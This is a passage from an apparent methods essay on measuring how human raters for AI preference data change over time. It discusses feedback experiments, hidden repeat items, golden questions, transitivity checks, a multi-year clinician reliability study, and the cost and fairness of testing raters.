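The tracking models described earlier can extend this approach from two periods to many, but they can't make up for badly chosen measuring items.

### How much of the improvement comes from feedback?

A company can measure the effect of feedback by withholding it from a random group of raters and comparing how much the two groups change. Suppose raters who get feedback go from 70% to 78% on the measuring items, and those who don't go from 70% to 75%. Feedback then accounts for about three points. The other five come from practice or from something else that changed for everyone.

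If 40 of the 200 raters received no feedback, and the company used two four-week periods as before, it could reliably detect an effect of about four points. An even split would reduce this to a little over three points but leave 100 people without feedback. To detect a three-point effect, the company would have to measure for longer.

### New and experienced raters on the same items

A rise in scores between January and June could come from experience, better instructions, easier items or a new rating screen. To separate the effect of experience from the others, the company can give new and experienced raters the same items in the same week.

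| | January items, tested in January | January items, tested in June | June items, tested in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters hired in January | 70% | 78% | 72% |
| Raters hired in June | – | 70% | 64% |

In June, the raters hired in January take January items they haven't seen. They score eight points higher than the new raters on both the January and June items, so experience seems to have helped. Both groups score six points lower on the June items, so those items are harder. If the company had looked only at its experienced raters' scores on current work, it would have seen a rise from 70% to 72% and missed most of their improvement.

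The new raters score 70% on the January items, as the first group did when they were new. This suggests that the instructions and the screen haven't made much difference. But if the new raters had scored 74%, the company couldn't have told whether it had written a better guide or hired better people. The best solution would be to hire everyone at once and delay the start for a random half. Few recruits would wait five months, but a delay of two or three weeks would cover the period when coral workers and classroom observers seem to have changed.

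The company should also leave out the January scores of raters who have since quit. Otherwise, weak raters leaving would look like experience.

In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator joined two experienced ones for the third round of labelling. The newcomer judged 66.7% of the items stigmatising, compared with 30.0% and 24.7% for the other two. Because all three labelled the items in the same round, differences in item difficulty can't explain the gap. But with only one newcomer, we can't tell whether inexperience or that person's own severity caused it.

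*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) found that annotators agreed much more when they labelled the same tweet at about the same time. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.98 for tweets that everyone labelled within a minute, and 0.33 lower for tweets labelled more than a day apart. Day-to-day drift in standards could have caused this drop, but so could tiredness or harder tweets in later batches, because the average gap grew from less than a day in the first two batches to more than 20 days in the seventh. Some annotators may also have been working together, since 0.98 is very high agreement for sentiment.

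To separate these explanations later, a company needs to record who rated each item and when, along with the topic, the model version and the guidelines in force. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest checking whether preferences still drift after adjusting for topic, model version and guideline changes, and looking for raters who shift together when the company changes something.

### What hidden repeats can detect

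*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude et al., 2026) is the clearest recent example of hidden repeats. Two experienced researchers labelled 1,000 uses of "rather than" in research papers by whether each use annoyed them. They worked in two batches, and in each batch 40 items from early in each person's sequence reappeared later under new identifiers, mixed in with the remaining items.

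One annotator kept the same label on 61 of 80 repeats (76%) and the other on 67 (84%). The first switched three items to "annoying" and four away from it, and the second switched two to it and none away. Neither showed a clear sign of drift toward or away from that label.

But the second annotator seemed to change between the batches, which they labelled on different days. The share of uses in 2026 papers that annoyed this person rose from 5.6% to 10.0%, though it stayed flat within each batch. The rise over the whole sequence was not quite significant (*p* = 0.07). The repeats couldn't have shown this change, because each item came back within the same batch. Even if items from the first batch had come back in the second, a rise of 4.4 points would have produced a net change of only three or four labels out of 80.

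A company should therefore have raters repeat items after both short and long gaps. Suppose raters give the same answer 80% of the time after a week and 70% after six months. They change 20% of their answers even within a week, and the further ten-point drop in agreement suggests that their standards have shifted. Detecting that difference takes about 290 repeats at each gap, which are easy to collect from a group of raters but slow to collect from one person. The one-week gap must still be long enough for raters to forget the item.

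When raters judge the same pair of answers again, the company should also swap the order. A rater who always picks the answer on the left will look perfectly consistent unless the order is reversed, which will make them look perfectly inconsistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale, and every rating repeated after a long delay was within one point of the original. That is encouraging, but the result would have been the same if every rating had risen by exactly one point, so it is better to report the average change and its direction.

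Sometimes repeats arise without planning. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) analyses the grammar of medieval Latin documents, in which the same stock phrases recur. Its author, working as the single annotator, gave repeated phrases the same grammatical labels more than 99% of the time, even weeks or months apart. The paper treats this figure as an upper limit, because repeated phrases are the easiest to label consistently. Chatbot users also ask many near-identical questions, so a company might find similar repeats in its own data.

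### Change without an answer key

Hidden repeats can show that raters have changed, but not whether they have improved. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to identify social influence techniques, such as flattery, in dialogues. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, then the first 30 again.

They kept only about 65% of their original labels, although the total number hardly changed (1,821 at first and 1,816 later). Use of the technique "labeling" rose by 46%, use of "liking" fell by 25%, and the most common switch was from "liking" to "labeling". Random changes of mind would not usually produce such a one-sided pattern.

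Annotators also became faster and more confident, but neither change shows that their labels were better. Markiewicz and colleagues had no gold answers, so they tested the labels by using them to teach language models. With 30 examples in the prompt, a model matched the annotators' labels on the main set of texts slightly better when the examples had later labels rather than earlier ones (a similarity score of 0.536 versus 0.521).

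This is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems, because the same people had labelled the main set. After the first round, they had also attended a session to clarify the task, so the main set and the later labels may just reflect the same revised understanding. Labels from outside experts would have been a better test.

People can also agree more with each other than with their own past judgments. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts. Their new scores correlated with each other at 0.678, more strongly than either person's new scores correlated with their own old ones. They may have adopted a common standard, but the texts included groups chosen for different levels of initial disagreement, some with scores more than 50 points apart. Choosing texts with large disagreements lowers the correlation between the two annotators' original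 scores, so that correlation would probably have risen somewhat on rescoring even if neither annotator had changed.

### Clinicians tested again after one and three years

Few organisations have retested raters over several years. One exception is an organisation that trains clinicians in Ontario to score how severely mental health problems affect children's lives, in areas such as school, mood and self-harm. *Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management* (Barwick, Urajnik and Moore, 2012) followed 455 of these clinicians. To qualify, they had to match expert scores closely on ten written cases. They scored ten more cases after one year and another ten after three.

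The main group consisted of 315 clinicians whom a central team had trained. Their scores stayed very close to the experts' scores.

| Scale | Correlation with experts at the start | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| School | 0.956 | 0.971 | 0.982 |
| Behaviour towards others | 0.953 | 0.885 | 0.945 |
| Self-harm | 0.994 | 0.970 | 0.977 |
| Total | 0.990 | 0.989 | 0.986 |

The clinicians improved on some scales and declined on others, and the changes were mostly small. Barwick and colleagues concluded that the results supported retesting every two years instead of every year.

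The results are probably more reassuring than they should be. Correlation is barely affected by a rater's severity, so a clinician who scored every child ten points too high could still have a correlation of 1. The follow-up cases were "booster" cases, and the paper doesn't report whether they were as difficult as the first ten. A few harder cases could explain the dip in the behaviour scale after one year, and anchor cases would have helped to test this.

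Only 193 of the 315 clinicians took the test after three years, and only 32 of another 140 who had been trained by their own organisations. Written cases are also easier to score than real ones. Barwick and colleagues cite an earlier study in which reliability was 0.90 on written cases and 0.66 on real case data. A company that tests raters only on written cases could miss a decline in their everyday work.

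### What can a company re-measure in preferences?

Some parts of a preference judgment have right answers, although no answer key can show whether someone's taste has improved. Experts can check whether a cited paper exists, whether a program runs, or which of two answers contains a false date. A company can track raters' accuracy on these questions, as the coral study did for coral.

Raters should choose between the answers before seeing the factual question, because the question might prompt them to check something they would otherwise have missed. The company should ask such questions about some ordinary items too, or raters will learn that a factual question means a test.

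For the preference itself, the company can use pairs where nearly everyone should choose the same answer. Liu and colleagues used a reward model to find such pairs in their work on golden questions. In most of six preference datasets, the model's choice matched the human choice on more than 90% of the pairs where its confidence was highest. They suggest that experts check the selected pairs. This check seems important because a reward model that scores long answers too highly may have the highest confidence on pairs where one answer is much longer.

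In a test with 90 annotators, getting all the golden questions right predicted accuracy on other items better than following explicit instructions such as "Please select the first option". This supports measuring ability with items that look like ordinary work.

The company can also measure how well raters follow its guidelines. When it changes a rule, it should score each piece of work by the rule in force when the work was done. It can then see how quickly each rater adapts without mistaking the rule change for a loss of ability.

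A company can measure a rater's consistency without an answer key. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters made the same choice three days later in 34 of 46 cases (74%) where they had called one answer much better, but in only 17 of 29 (59%) where they had called it slightly better. A company should therefore compare a rater's consistency over time separately for each strength of preference. Otherwise, a rater may seem to have become less consistent only because the model's answers have become closer in quality.

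*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes a check that doesn't require repeating any comparison. If a rater prefers answer A to B and B to C, they should usually prefer A to C. Someone who chooses at random will contradict themselves on a quarter of all triples. If the three answers have a clear order and the rater gets each comparison right with probability *q*, the contradiction rate is *q*(1 − *q*), which is about 5% when *q* is 0.95 and 16% when it is 0.80. A rater who always picks the longer answer will pass this check, as they would with hidden repeats.

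None of these measures can show whether a new preference is better than the old one. If raters gradually come to favour shorter answers, hidden repeats may reveal the shift, but the company still has to decide whether it wants shorter answers, perhaps by asking the people who use its model.

### Cost and fairness

In the example with 200 raters, measuring ability takes about 330 hours of work a week if each comparison takes five minutes. That is 5% of the raters' time if each of them judges 400 pairs a week. If the measuring items come from ordinary work, most of this time isn't wasted, because the company can still use the labels.

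Labelling the measuring items could take a lot of expert time. If every rater gets different items and three experts label each one, the experts need about 1,000 hours a week. If 50 raters share each item, the experts have only 80 items to label, which takes 20 hours a week, but raters are more likely to recognise the items or discuss them.

Raters also have a legitimate interest in knowing how they are judged. The company can tell them from the start that some of their work is a test, roughly how much, and how it uses the scores, without revealing which items are tests. It should pay the usual rate for test items. If an experiment withholds feedback from some raters, they shouldn't lose pay or work for improving more slowly.

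Tying pay to the test items may also change how people work. The model in the golden-question paper assumes that annotators reduce their effort when they are well above the pass mark. Adding test items then helps less than it would if effort stayed the same. Hata and colleagues found little sign that workers did this when they varied the pass mark on Mechanical Turk, so it may matter less in practice.

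Frequent tests can be unfair even when every item is good. Suppose a company dismisses anyone who scores below 75% on a weekly 20-item test. A rater whose true accuracy stays at 80% has a 20% chance of failing in any one week and an 89% chance of failing at least once in ten weeks. The company should therefore base decisions about someone's job on several months of results, and confirm a low score with new items before acting on it.

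Raters should also be able to challenge the answer key. In the *SemStyle* project, workers successfully challenged some gold answers, and the researchers revised or removed questions that workers consistently got wrong. The company can publish the answers once it has retired the items. If a challenge succeeds, the company should rescore everyone who saw that item, because people rarely appeal against mistakes in their favour.
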